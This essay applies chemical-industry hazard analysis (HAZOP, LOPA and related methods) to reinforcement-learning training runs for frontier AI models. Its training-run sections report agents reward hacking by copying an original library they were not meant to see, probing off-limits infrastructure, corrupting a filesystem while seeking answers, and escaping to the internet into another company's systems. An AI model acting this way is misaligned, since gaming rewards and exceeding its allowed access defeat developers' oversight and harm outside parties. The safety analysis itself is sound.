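# Applying process-industry hazard analysis to frontier model training runs

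## Hazard analysis before start-up, and the parts of a training run

In a process hazard analysis, a team works out what could go wrong in a plant that handles dangerous chemicals, and what would stop it. Chemical manufacturers and oil refiners do one before a new plant starts up and repeat it for as long as the plant runs. They mostly use two methods. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team goes through the design piece by piece and looks for ways the plant could depart from it. In a layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA), the team takes one possible accident at a time and checks whether there are enough independent safeguards between the first fault and the harm.

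Training runs for frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, might also deserve a hazard analysis before they start. Companies now train these models partly as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands, and one run can use tens of thousands of separate computer environments. Even before release, agents have crashed the machines they were working on, and some runs have taught models habits that their developers did not want. To judge whether the chemical industry's methods would help, one needs to know what they require of a plant and what a training run consists of.

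### What the law asks of a plant

In the United States, the duty comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator. Its older chemical standards dealt mainly with routine daily exposure and equipment specifications, and did little to address a single large release. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the notice that introduced the present rule, describes the accidents that exposed this gap. A gas release at Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. The next year, a release at Institute, West Virginia, injured 135, and the investigation persuaded OSHA that it had to look beyond its existing standards. Later accidents in the United States killed 24 people at a Phillips 66 plant in October 1989, 17 at Arco Chemical and two at BASF in July 1990, and eight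 at IMC in May 1991.

Europe had already adopted the Seveso Directive on major accident hazards after the Flixborough and Seveso accidents of the 1970s. OSHA proposed its own rule in July 1990. Four months later, Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments, which required OSHA to issue a chemical process safety standard.

Organization Resources Counselors, a consulting group that advised OSHA, argued against writing the rule as a catalog of approved equipment. It cited OSHA's own finding, from a program of special inspections, that such standards "tend to freeze technology." The rule therefore requires each employer to study its own process and address what it finds. This makes the approach conceivable for AI training, where an official list of approved designs would probably be out of date within months.

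OSHA's rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (section 1910.119 of the federal workplace regulations), covers processes that hold certain toxic or reactive chemicals above set quantities, and most that hold 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid. OSHA's *Process Safety Management* (2000), a plain-language booklet, says the rule lists more than 130 chemicals and describes the hazard analysis as its key provision.

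Before the analysis begins, the employer must compile written information about the process. This includes the properties of the chemicals, diagrams of the equipment, the safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature and pressure, and the consequences of going outside those limits. The team doing the analysis needs expertise in engineering and operations. At least one member must be an employee with experience of that process, and one must know the method of analysis. The team must consider earlier incidents that could have ended in catastrophe, human factors, the siting of the plant, and what would happen if the existing controls failed. The employer must then resolve the team's recommendations, document how it did so, and keep the records for the life of the process.

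The timing of the analysis matters most for the comparison with AI. At a new plant, the employer must finish the analysis and resolve or carry out its recommendations before any highly hazardous chemical enters the process. A team then updates the analysis at least every five years. A modification big enough to change the written safety information requires a new pre-startup review, regardless of the five-year schedule.

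### Between a checklist and a full risk calculation

The rule accepts six named methods, plus any "appropriate equivalent methodology." A checklist compares the plant with a list of known problems, so it is unlikely to catch problems that the people who wrote the list didn't foresee. In a what-if study, the team asks open questions about possible failures. Many companies combine the two, and the rule counts the combination as a separate method. In failure mode and effects analysis, the team considers how each component could fail and what would follow. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The sixth method, HAZOP, dates from the late 1960s and is still the most common choice.

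HAZOP is a qualitative method that produces a list of scenarios with their causes, consequences and existing safeguards, which the team ranks by judgment. Kazarians and Busby (2018), in *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry*, describe two problems with this ranking. Two teams may rank similar scenarios differently, so one plant gets an extra safeguard and a similar plant does not. A ranking such as "undesirable" also does not show how reliable the extra safeguard would have to be.

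Quantitative risk analysis, at the other end, calculates the frequency of accidents in detail. It grew out of the nuclear and aerospace industries, and it takes so much time and labor that process companies keep it for special cases. LOPA emerged in the 1990s as a compromise, with estimates good to about a factor of ten. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers, which set out the method in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), describes it there as the "much-needed middle ground."

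LOPA's absence from OSHA's list makes sense because, as Kazarians and Busby point out, the method does not identify hazards and needs a HAZOP or similar study to supply the scenarios. Regulators can still require both. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* requires refiners to follow the hazard analysis, within six months, with LOPA or an equally effective method for every scenario that could lead to a major incident. The same order applies in any new field, because the second study covers only the scenarios that the first one identified.

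### One rollout, from task to weight update

A training run is one continuous process of adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The runs relevant here use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026), which describes the service that supplies Amazon's training runs with computer environments, traces a rollout from beginning to end.

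The task in their example is a software repair, specified by a description of the problem, a snapshot of the project's code, and tests that show whether a repair works. For each rollout, the service starts a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with the necessary software already installed. The model then alternates between writing out its reasoning and acting through tool calls, which *TVCACHE* (2026) defines as specially formatted passages that correspond to functions outside the model. Ordinary software detects each tool call, runs the command in the sandbox and returns the result. Files and background processes persist between calls, so the agent can build on its earlier work. In the traces that Yan and colleagues sampled, a sandbox was idle for 74 to 91 percent of the time it existed while the model generated its next action.

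Most sandboxes depend on outside services. Programming work needs software packages, which normally come from the internet, but developers have good reasons to keep agents off the internet. As a compromise, OpenAI let agents install packages from an internal mirror that many sandboxes shared, according to its technical report on a security incident of July 2026. Its research sandboxes also offered a command line, Python and a browser. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar platform, where the training software sets network permissions for each task. It may, for example, give an agent access to the Python package service but not the JavaScript one. Supporting services like these run outside the sandboxes, and a great many sandboxes can reach them.

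When the agent stops, Amazon's trainer begins grading by extracting the agent's changes as a patch. It then applies the patch in a second sandbox, which is fresh by default, and runs the tests there. Other developers do this differently. *Rufus-Air* (2026) runs the tests in the same sandbox where the agent worked, and uses either a set of rules or a language model as the grader. This is simpler, but anything the agent left behind is still there during grading. Either way, grading reduces a long piece of work to very little information. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), each reward function returns one number, and the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers.

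Even without cheating, grades can vary with the test environment. Yan and colleagues tested 500 reference patches, which are known good solutions, and found that 15 received different verdicts depending on conditions in the sandbox. Eleven of the 15 changed because of a safeguard that blocked the sandbox's outgoing network access.

The reward then goes to the learner, the part of the system that changes the weights. Amazon's runs use group relative policy optimization, which compares several rollouts of the same task with one another. In its usual form each rollout gets an "advantage":

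advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose eight rollouts attempt a task, two pass with a reward of 1, and six fail with 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The learner makes the actions in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, while other rollouts continue.

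The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. Staff can resume training from it, evaluate it or build another model on it. Huang and colleagues explain that periodic evaluations follow much the same path as training, except that the scores are used to measure the model and not to update its weights. A monitor may cover all of this, reading the agents' actions or reasoning and raising alerts, but not every run has one. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning had concentrated on staff use of coding agents, and the company extended it across training and evaluation of its frontier models only after the July incident.

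Training runs use too many sandboxes for a person to monitor. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, about 26,000 per run, with as many as 11,858 existing at once. A single unit of DeepSeek's platform serves roughly 3 million sandboxes a day.

### How a run can do harm before release

An AI model can be dangerous before its release, because an agent in training already acts on real computers. In Amazon's system, the code the model writes runs with administrator rights in a container that shares the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, with other workloads. Yan and colleagues treat the trainer, the graders and the cluster's control software as trusted, and the model's code as untrusted.

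DeepSeek's experience supports this caution. Huang and colleagues report that one agent crashed the kernel by running an ordinary file search, and another crashed it by running commands in its own container that were intended for a separate target machine. Neither agent was trying to break anything. A third agent, trying to reach protected files in search of answers, corrupted a filesystem and forced it to shut down. The damage can also extend beyond the developer's own machines. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation got onto the internet and into another company's production systems.

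The terms process engineers use in hazard analysis transfer fairly well to training runs. A *hazard* is a condition or property of a system that can lead to harm. InformIT's *An Introduction to Chemical Process Safety*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a pressurized tank holding 500 kilograms of ammonia. The tank is a hazard even if it stands for decades without hurting anyone. In a training run, a package service is a hazard in the same sense if thousands of agents can reach it and it has a connection to the outside.

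An *initiating event* is the fault or action that starts an accident sequence. AIChE defines it as the minimum combination of failures or errors needed to start one. At the plant, it might be a control that sticks while a tank is filling. In a training run, it can be as ordinary as a missing file or a broken tool. OpenAI found that its agents probed their surroundings especially often when expected tools or internet access were unavailable.

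A *safeguard* is anything that interrupts the sequence or limits the consequences. The California Department of Industrial Relations gives the examples of a high-level switch that shuts off a pump and a diked wall around a tank. In a training run, the equivalent is a set of network rules that blocks a sandbox's outgoing traffic. A safeguard can be missing even when people believe it is in place. Amazon's engineers checked six sandboxes labeled as cut off from the outside, and all six reached the internet, because only one modified version of the software installed the block. The current version applies the label only if it also installs the rules.

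*Reward hacking* is harder to translate. OpenAI uses the term for a model finding an unintended way to earn reward without doing the task as its designers meant. Equipment doesn't respond to incentives, so the nearest plant example involves people. If managers paid a maintenance crew by the number of work orders it closed, the crew could close orders without making the repairs, and the monthly figures would still look good. In OpenAI's example, a training task required an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward.

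If one of the two successes in the group of eight had copied its answer, both would still have an advantage of +1.73, and the update would reinforce the copying exactly as strongly as the honest work. This is the second way a run does harm before release. It has no parallel in chemistry, where a relief valve that sticks once is not trained to stick again. OpenAI reviewed its agents' recorded reasoning and found that cheating of this general kind had risen over the training runs that fed into the July incident. Probing of off-limits infrastructure also rose over the course of one of those runs. The company was examining its own records after the event, and it concedes that cheating is hard to distinguish from the clever shortcuts developers often want agents to find. Still, the increases are what one would expect from the arithmetic. The habit also persists after the run because it is in the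 weights. OpenAI isolated the checkpoints of the whole model family and halted work on models derived from it.

Developers do take precautions. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes network restrictions that the agent cannot modify and a project history that stays hidden while the agent works, so that a reward is more likely to mean a finished task. Before training starts, Amazon's engineers check that each task's reference patch passes the tests and that an empty patch fails. This check removed two tasks in which the empty patch passed, so an agent could have earned full reward without doing anything.

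That check was a small pre-startup review, and it worked because the fault was already in the design. The missing network block was also a design fault, and a team with the right diagrams could have found either one before launch. But ammonia's properties stay the same throughout a plant's operation, while a training run is meant to change the agent. Some of what OpenAI found developed during training, because the wrong behavior was being rewarded without anyone knowing. It is therefore unclear whether a study made before launch can find the hazards of such a run.

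## Deviation from design intent: how a HAZOP works

HAZOP grew out of trouble that Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company, had with its new plants in the 1960s, when it was scaling up its processes quickly. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls that one plant took about three years to reach full capacity and that ICI abandoned another within six months of starting it. ICI did review its designs, but according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *HAZOP*, a guide for defense projects, the company concluded that the quality of a review depended too heavily on who was on the team.

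ICI developed HAZOP from method study, which improves work by questioning each step. Managers there already used a related technique, critical examination, to test their decisions. Ken Gee, a production manager, applied it to the design of a new phenol plant, according to *Trevor Kletz*, Flavell-While's profile of the ICI safety adviser who later promoted HAZOP and is sometimes credited with inventing it. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) describes a three-person team that met three days a week for four months. Crawley dates the phenol study to 1964 but regards Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell as the real instigators of HAZOP. They led a trial of the fully developed method on a boiler plant in 1968.

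Courses outside ICI began only in 1974, shortly after the explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people. A British industry guide followed in 1977. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) made the method an international standard in 2001, IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)*, and replaced it with a second edition in 2016. The standard lets a team study a pipe, a step in a procedure, a signal in a control system or even a clause in a contract.

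### One feed line, step by step

In a hypothetical plant, operators fill a reactor with solvent and a first ingredient, start the stirrer and turn on the cooling water. A pump then sends a second ingredient, B, from a storage tank through a control valve into the reactor. The two ingredients react as they meet, and the cooling water carries away the heat.

Before the first meeting, the study leader usually divides the plant into nodes. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, starts with the first major vessel and treats each inlet line, the vessel and each outlet line as separate nodes. Under the IEC standard, the team must be able to adequately define each node's purpose, and complex or risky systems get smaller nodes. Here the feed line, with its pump and valve, is one node, and the cooling-water circuit is another.

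The process designer then explains the node's design intent. IEC defines this as the designer's "desired, or specified range of behaviour," so it should include limits as well as targets. For the feed line, the statement might read:

*Once the stirrer and cooling are running, deliver 500 kilograms of B an hour from the tank to the reactor, starting at 9:00 and continuing for four hours, at 20°C, with its stabilizer and free of water.*

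The upper limit on flow depends on the cooling. Suppose each kilogram of B gives off 600 kilojoules as it reacts. At the intended rate:

heat released = 500 × 600 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 83 kilowatts

If the cooling water can remove at most 120 kilowatts, the highest flow the reactor can tolerate for long is:

120 × 3,600 ÷ 600 = 720 kilograms an hour

A control valve that sticks fully open might let through 1,000 kilograms an hour, which would give off about 167 kilowatts.

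The team takes its parameters, the properties it will question, from the statement of intent. Here they are flow, temperature, composition, timing and order. Primatech warns that many teams pick parameters from a checklist instead, so they probably miss scenarios. If the designer had not mentioned the stabilizer, for instance, the team would have had less reason to ask what happens without it.

Next, the team combines the parameters with guidewords. The meanings below are IEC's, and the examples are from the feed line.

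| Guideword | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No (or not) | Complete negation of the design intent | Nothing flows |
| More | Quantitative increase | 1,000 kilograms an hour |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | 200 kilograms an hour |
| As well as | Qualitative modification/increase | B arrives with water in it |
| Part of | Qualitative modification/decrease | B arrives without its stabilizer |
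| Reverse | Logical opposite of the design intent | Reactor contents flow back toward the tank |
| Other than | Complete substitution | A different chemical flows |
| Early | Relative to the clock time | Feeding starts at 8:30 |
| Late | Relative to the clock time | Feeding starts at 11:00 |
| Before | Relating to order or sequence | Feeding starts before the stirrer |
| After | Relating to order or sequence | Feeding continues after the cooling stops |

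The guide words "early" and "before" are easy to confuse. An action is "early" relative to the clock and "before" relative to another action. If the stirrer should start first but starts late, a feed that begins on time at 9:00 comes before it without being early.

Five parameters and eleven guidewords make 55 combinations, and many are useless. "No temperature", for example, means nothing. The leader normally strikes these out in advance, although Crawley remembers teams so used to applying every guideword to every parameter that they challenged any omission. Other combinations need interpretation. For "as well as flow", the team can ask what else could happen while the liquid is flowing. Primatech suggests a chemical reaction as one answer, because some liquids can polymerize in a pipe and block it.

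For each deviation that makes sense, the team works through a series of questions, which the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) present as a flow chart. If the deviation is "more flow", for example, they ask whether it is possible, what could cause it, whether it would be hazardous or stop the plant from running efficiently, and whether the operator would know. If the existing safeguards look too weak, they ask what change would help, whether it is worth the cost and who will be responsible for it. The team answers mostly from experience and judgment, but may ask for calculations where the risk is large.

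The worksheet for the feed line might include these rows:

| Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Existing safeguards | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Pump trips; control valve sticks shut; operator leaves a hand valve closed | Production stops; a pump running against a closed valve overheats and may leak | Low-flow alarm | Instrument engineer: stop the pump automatically at low flow |
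| More flow | Control valve sticks open; flow meter reads low | Heat builds up faster than the cooling removes it; the vessel may rupture | High-flow alarm; relief valve | Instrument engineer: add a temperature sensor that closes a second feed valve |
| Less temperature | Cold weather chills the tank | B reacts too slowly and accumulates, then reacts all at once when the reactor warms up | Reactor temperature display | Process engineer: set a minimum reactor temperature for feeding |
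| Reverse flow | Pump stops while the reactor is under pressure | Reactor contents enter the storage tank and react there | One-way valve | Design engineer: close the feed valve automatically when the pump stops |
| Water as well as B | Rain enters the tank; supplier delivers a contaminated load | Water reacts with B and releases gas | Supplier's certificate | Operations manager: test the tank before each batch |
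| Chemical other than B | Driver unloads into the wrong tank | Unplanned reaction in the tank or reactor | Labels on the connections | Design engineer: give B's tank a fitting that no other hose matches |
| Feed before stirring | Operator skips a step | B collects unmixed and reacts violently when the stirrer starts | Written procedure | Instrument engineer: keep the feed valve shut until the stirrer and cooling are running |

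One cause of "more flow" is harder to notice than the other. If the valve sticks open, the flow meter shows the excess and the alarm sounds. If the meter reads low, the control system opens the valve further to compensate, the display still shows 500, and an alarm connected to the same meter stays silent. The recommended sensor therefore measures temperature and closes a different valve. A HAZOP team may well notice that the alarm and the control system share a meter, but LOPA formally requires checking for this kind of overlap.

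The meeting is for finding problems, and the New South Wales guidelines advise against spending it on solving them. If the fix for a problem isn't obvious, someone works on it outside the meeting and the team moves on. To save work, the minutes can leave out deviations that need no action. But the guidelines call for recording the safeguards even then, so that nobody later removes one without knowing what it was for.

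When the team finishes a line, it highlights that line on the drawing and starts the next. After the last line, it reviews the drawing as a whole, using prompts such as emergency shutdown and the failure of power or other services.

### The team, its leader and its drawings

A typical team has five to eight people. For a new chemical plant, the New South Wales guidelines suggest an independent chairperson, the engineers responsible for the project design, the process, the electrical systems and the instruments, and the manager who will run the plant. At least one member must have the authority to approve changes, including expensive ones. Most of these people know the design well because they produced it. Primatech sees this as a groupthink risk and suggests adding a senior engineer with no experience of the process.

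The leader has to help the team find problems without pointing them out. Crawley argues that a leader who recognizes a scenario from an earlier study should still keep quiet about it, because a team that hears the answers loses its motivation. Asking what would happen if this pump tripped or that valve closed, and then what else could stop the flow, is more helpful than reciting "no flow". The leader should also notice a raised eyebrow or a hesitant "errr!", since it may come from someone who disagrees but doesn't feel able to say so. Fatigue can set in within five minutes, and Crawley advises stopping when it does, even halfway through a node.

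Primatech estimates that a HAZOP takes about two hours for a simple node, two to four for a medium one, and four to six or more for a complex one. A plant with 100 medium nodes would need 200 to 400 hours of meetings, or roughly 50 to 100 half-day sessions.

The team's main document is the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows how the pipes, valves, instruments and controls connect. Members also need layout drawings, safety data sheets and operating procedures. In a batch process like the one above, conditions change from step to step, so a diagram alone is not enough. The Ministry of Defence guide calls for a list of every step, with the state of the equipment, the condition for moving on, and any alarm or stop that triggers automatically if the step takes too long.

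The IEC standard requires an accurate and complete description of the design before the study starts, and the team should have any errors corrected by then. Amazon's sandboxes, for example, were mislabeled as cut off from the internet, so a team working from the labels would have listed the network block as an existing safeguard and perhaps recommended nothing.

### One valve in four kinds of analysis

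HAZOP's relation to the other methods is clearest with a single fault. Suppose the control valve on the feed line sticks open.

In a HAZOP, a stuck valve is a *cause*. The team starts with the deviation, "more flow," and asks what could produce it. It also finds causes that don't involve a valve fault, such as a faulty flow meter or an operator entering the wrong rate. Beginners often confuse deviations with causes, partly because the same event can be either, depending on the node. Primatech gives the example of a one-way valve installed backwards, which is a deviation in a study of the maintenance procedure but a cause of "no flow" in a study of the pipe.

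Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a component such as a valve. The analyst lists the ways it can fail, called *failure modes*, and works out the effects of each. A valve might stick open, stick shut or leak. According to the New South Wales guidelines, the analyst asks whether the plant can tolerate the failure, not why it happened. This makes FMEA thorough about equipment, but it usually doesn't consider operators separately and is poor at finding combinations of failures.

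In a what-if study, someone asks a question such as "What if the feed valve sticks open?" The US Department of Energy (2004), in its handbook on process hazard analysis, describes this method as less structured. The answer may be just as good as in a HAZOP, but the study depends on experienced people thinking of the right questions, because it has no guidewords to bring up the valve if nobody thinks of it.

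In a fault tree, the accident is the *top event*, here "the reactor ruptures." The valve sticking open is a *basic event* near the bottom of the tree, one of several that could each cause overfeeding. Overfeeding ruptures the reactor only if both protective systems, the temperature shutoff and the relief valve, also fail, so the tree joins these three events through an AND gate. The tree makes such combinations explicit, whereas HAZOP concentrates on single failures, as the Ministry of Defence points out. But the analyst has to know which accident to start from, and HAZOP is a way to find it.

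### Three premises

Even if a team carries out the procedure perfectly, its analysis depends on three premises, each of which could fail in a training run.

A HAZOP assumes that accidents begin as deviations from the design intent. In the Department of Energy's standard example, a cooling-water pump fails, the temperature of a reaction rises above its normal limit, and the vessel may explode if nothing corrects it. The temperature leaves its intended range before anyone gets hurt, so a search for deviations can find the accident in advance. The New South Wales guidelines say the guidewords will explore "every conceivable way in which operation could deviate from the design intention." Even a search that achieved this would cover every accident only if every accident involved a deviation. Advocates of systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions, argue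 that some accidents happen while every part works as designed.

*Someone can state the intent.* Primatech says this is simple in concept but challenging in practice, and that no universal standard exists for what the statement should include. Under the IEC standard, formally verifying the intent is outside the study, though the leader should make sure it is accurate. Most documented intents, according to the standard, cover only basic functions under normal conditions.

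A HAZOP needs specific statements of design intent, and a specific statement can leave something out. Adding "and causes no harm" to every statement would make every accident a deviation by definition, but it would give the team little help in finding causes, because applying a guideword to get "more harm" does not suggest a cause the way "more flow" does. For a training task, it is easy to write "the agent repairs the software and the tests pass" but much harder to specify what counts as a genuine repair, and a reward-hacking agent exploits whatever the specification omits.

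*A system can be examined node by node.* If the cooling fails while B continues to flow at 500 kilograms an hour, the feed line still meets its statement of intent. The team has to find this accident when it studies the cooling circuit, and someone has to remember that the feed is still running. Primatech recommends extra "global" nodes for events that affect several parts of a plant, such as a power failure, and for scenarios with causes in more than one place. It expects different ways of dividing a plant to give equivalent results, but acknowledges that nobody has proven this empirically.

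The obvious nodes in a training run are the sandbox, the grader and the learner. When the learner reinforces a copied answer that the grader has rewarded, it is working as intended, so a team that studied only the learner would find nothing wrong.

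## Completeness: what HAZOP studies find and miss

HAZOP teams miss hazards even in chemical plants, where the method's premises hold better than they would in a training run. A study's completeness is the share of a plant's real accident scenarios that it lists. If a plant could have a serious accident in 200 ways and the team lists 150, the study is 75 percent complete. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, also define a version that weights each source of risk by its expected loss. By that measure, a team that misses 50 small leaks may do better than one that misses a single way for the reactor to rupture.

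Either version is hard to calculate because nobody has the full list of 200. Taylor and colleagues suggest comparing the study with a second method, with accidents at similar plants, or with what later goes wrong at the same plant. Each comparison has a bias. A second method may miss the same scenarios. Accident records contain the scenarios that everybody missed, and leave out those that a study found and engineers then removed. Because serious accidents are rare, ten years without one at a single plant is weak evidence that its HAZOP was complete.

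A team could also raise its completeness by listing every conceivable problem. Taylor and colleagues therefore measure discrimination too, which is the proportion of listed hazards that turn out to be real.

### One distillation unit, examined four ways

Their test case was a unit that Grindsted Products, a Danish chemical company, was building to boil methanol off another product in batches. The main danger was a release of hot methanol followed by a fire. A team that included the plant's designer and its safety officer first carried out a HAZOP from the drawings. They then did an action error analysis, asking what would happen if the operator did each step of the operating procedure too early, too late, for too long, on the wrong object and so on. Next they spent 20 minutes on a checklist based on about 2,000 past accidents. Finally, they inspected the plant before and during its start-up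 in November 1980.

HAZOP and the action error analysis together found 99 percent of the roughly 200 significant hazards that could have been identified from the drawings. The checklist added one more. Another 20 or so hazards could not have been identified from the drawings. For example, a drain on the heating jacket pointed at a neighboring pipe, so hot water would have splashed the operator. Counting these, the desk studies found about 90 percent of the significant hazards, and about 90 percent of the hazards they listed proved significant.

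HAZOP alone would not have done this well. It missed many hazards in which an operator opens a valve by mistake or forgets to close it after an earlier step, mainly because the team did not yet have the operating procedures. In a batch plant the normal position of a valve changes from step to step, so without the procedures the team often had no intended position to compare against. The action error analysis led to 23 changes to the plant.

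For an ordinary plant, 90 percent is probably too high. The figure is based on the assumption that the team had found every hazard by the end of commissioning, but Taylor and colleagues expected to learn more from several years of operation and called their account a "Half Term Report." They also worked in more detail than they thought a normal project would justify.

### Against other methods and against real accidents

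In Finland, Suokas and Karvonen compared manual HAZOPs with computer-generated fault trees (*A comparison of automatic fault tree construction with hazard and operability study*, 1985). They studied part of a phenol plant and a system that feeds black liquor, a by-product of papermaking. The HAZOPs found hazardous deviations that the fault trees missed, mostly because the computer's models of the components were incomplete. The fault trees were more accurate about some of the causes.

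A more recent comparison was much less favorable to HAZOP. In *Results Matter*, MacGregor reanalyzed the drawings from three HAZOPs of oil and gas facilities using a method called process flow failure modes, in which the facilitator follows the flow through the plant before the meeting and lists how each component could fail. The HAZOP teams had listed 822 causes, and MacGregor's reanalysis listed 1,682. At the largest facility, a refinery unit that turns heavy oil into lighter products and coke, 95 causes appeared only in the HAZOP and 1,024 only in the reanalysis.

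MacGregor promotes the rival method, and for two of the three facilities compared a real team's HAZOP with a list that no team had reviewed in a meeting. A long list of causes is also easier to produce than a list of accidents. MacGregor's own rough guess is that one missed cause in ten could lead to a release, and that one in ten of those would lack adequate safeguards, so about one in a hundred would matter. Even so, the gaps at the refinery unit were not all trivial, since the HAZOP had left out some equipment entirely and the later review made 29 recommendations about it.

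Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, started from accidents instead. They collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants, added 18 from an accident database, and judged which of the contributing factors a plant-wide analysis would have identified. The four methods were HAZOP, action error analysis, FMEA and a management checklist called MORT. The results were:

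| Part of the system | Share of contributing factors identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66 percent |
| Human actions | 49 percent |
| Management and information | 33 percent |
| Overall | 55 percent |

Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the process were the hardest causes to identify. The figures combine all four methods, so HAZOP's own score could be higher or lower. They are also judgments about hypothetical studies. The evaluators already knew how each incident had happened, which may have made the causes look easier to find than they were.

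The pattern is more useful than the totals. It fits the Grindsted results, where HAZOP did worst on operating errors, and it is not encouraging for AI. A training run also has physical equipment, but many of its possible failures involve instructions, permissions, scores and what staff believe about the system's state. These seem closer to the categories in which the methods missed half or two-thirds of the factors.

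### Two teams, or seven, on the same plant

Another way to estimate completeness is to have two teams study the same plant separately. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, did this at several sites with teams of equal expertise. The teams' findings overlapped by 80 percent, and each team missed 5 percent of the major accident scenarios that the other found.

If the two teams' oversights were unrelated, each team would be about 95 percent complete on major scenarios, and the share that both missed would be tiny:

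0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one scenario in 400

But the two teams' oversights are probably related, because both teams work from the same drawings and chemical data and have learned the same method. A dangerous reaction that nobody at the site knows about would be missing from both lists without reducing the overlap between them.

ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001, was a larger exercise of this kind. Seven teams, including the British safety regulator and a Dutch research institute, analyzed the same ammonia store, which had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank. HAZOP was only one of several methods they used. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that the teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail, but that every team identified the most important events.

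The teams agreed much less about how likely these events were. Six of them estimated frequencies for a common set of accidents:

| Event | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A four-inch pipe breaks | Once in 1,400 years | Once in 17,000 years | 12 |
| The refrigerated tank ruptures | Once in 1 million years | Once in 100 million years | 100 |
| A ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | Once in 170 years | Once in 240,000 years | 1,400 |
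| A truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | Once in 270 years | Once in 6.7 million years | 25,000 |

Some of the spread came from choices about what to count. For one pipeline, the teams analyzed lengths ranging from 10 to 1,000 meters. The six teams still agreed fairly well on which accidents were most and least likely. The seventh team counted the independent faults or errors needed to cause each accident, without estimating frequencies, and disagreed about some of the extremes. It ranked the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely events, whereas all the others ranked it among the least likely. It also ranked the failure of the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, whereas most of the others ranked it among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that counting barriers is not enough without judging how good each one is.

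Teams can agree and still be wrong, because teams that follow the same handbook will share its mistakes. *Benchmark risk analysis models*, a Dutch comparison of five sets of risk-analysis tools, found that results fell mostly within a factor of ten and were closest where official handbooks prescribed the method.

### Hazards that went unstudied, unnoticed or unresolved

Hazards that HAZOP can find sometimes still cause accidents. In 1984, a HAZOP team studying drilling on the Clyde oil platform examined the degasser, a vessel that removes gas from drilling mud. The team saw that a large inflow of gas could blow out the column of liquid that seals the gas in. Crawley recalls that the designers made the seal deeper. On Deepwater Horizon, the rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the degasser was an off-the-shelf unit with no design parameters, and the gas blew out its seal. Crawley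 thinks the findings from Clyde could have reduced the damage and possibly saved the rig, though this is a hindsight judgment by an advocate of HAZOP.

More often, teams neglect an activity rather than a piece of equipment. Process Improvement Institute estimates that 70 to 80 percent of major accidents happen outside continuous operation, for example during start-up, shutdown or maintenance. Yet over 80 percent of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited did not study these activities properly. It considers this by far the main reason that teams miss scenarios and wants the industry to fix it before addressing HAZOP's other limitations.

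Crawley also describes the collapse of a tank on an offshore platform, where two saltwater tanks shared a vent. The flow into the upper tank had roughly doubled over five years, and its level control was unreliable, so staff had started to control the level with the overflow pipe. During an upset, water backed up into the vent line and blocked it. When the feed then stopped, air could not get in, and the vacuum crushed a tank. The investigators rejected several explanations before they ran a HAZOP on the drawings, where a guideword led someone to think about the slope of the vent line. Crawley writes that a HAZOP would "probably not" have identified the hazard beforehand, although a review of the changes might have.

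At Grindsted, the team's analysis identified the most dangerous fault, but the team did not fully fix it. One failure in the control computer's output could open the valve at the bottom of the still at any time and release boiling methanol. The team changed some interlocks in response, but hesitated to add a second valve because thick residue might freeze in it. The action sheet was ambiguous, and the partial fix made it easy to move on. In the last days of testing, a simple check showed that the same failure could still open the valve. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a team should reanalyze its solutions.

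This was probably not unusual. AIChE's *PHAs Common Misses Significant Risks* lists lack of follow-up as one of ten common failings of hazard analyses, and Crawley says some companies treat HAZOP as a necessary evil and then overlook the actions it recommends.

It is hard to say how common each kind of failure is. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) drew on chemical accident investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency. By MacGregor's summary, the paper covered 21 incidents that killed 39 people and injured 282, and the most frequent contributing failure was not identifying a credible cause in the analysis. But Kaszniak used the investigations as examples of problems in hazard analyses, so the sample may well exaggerate the role of those problems in accidents.

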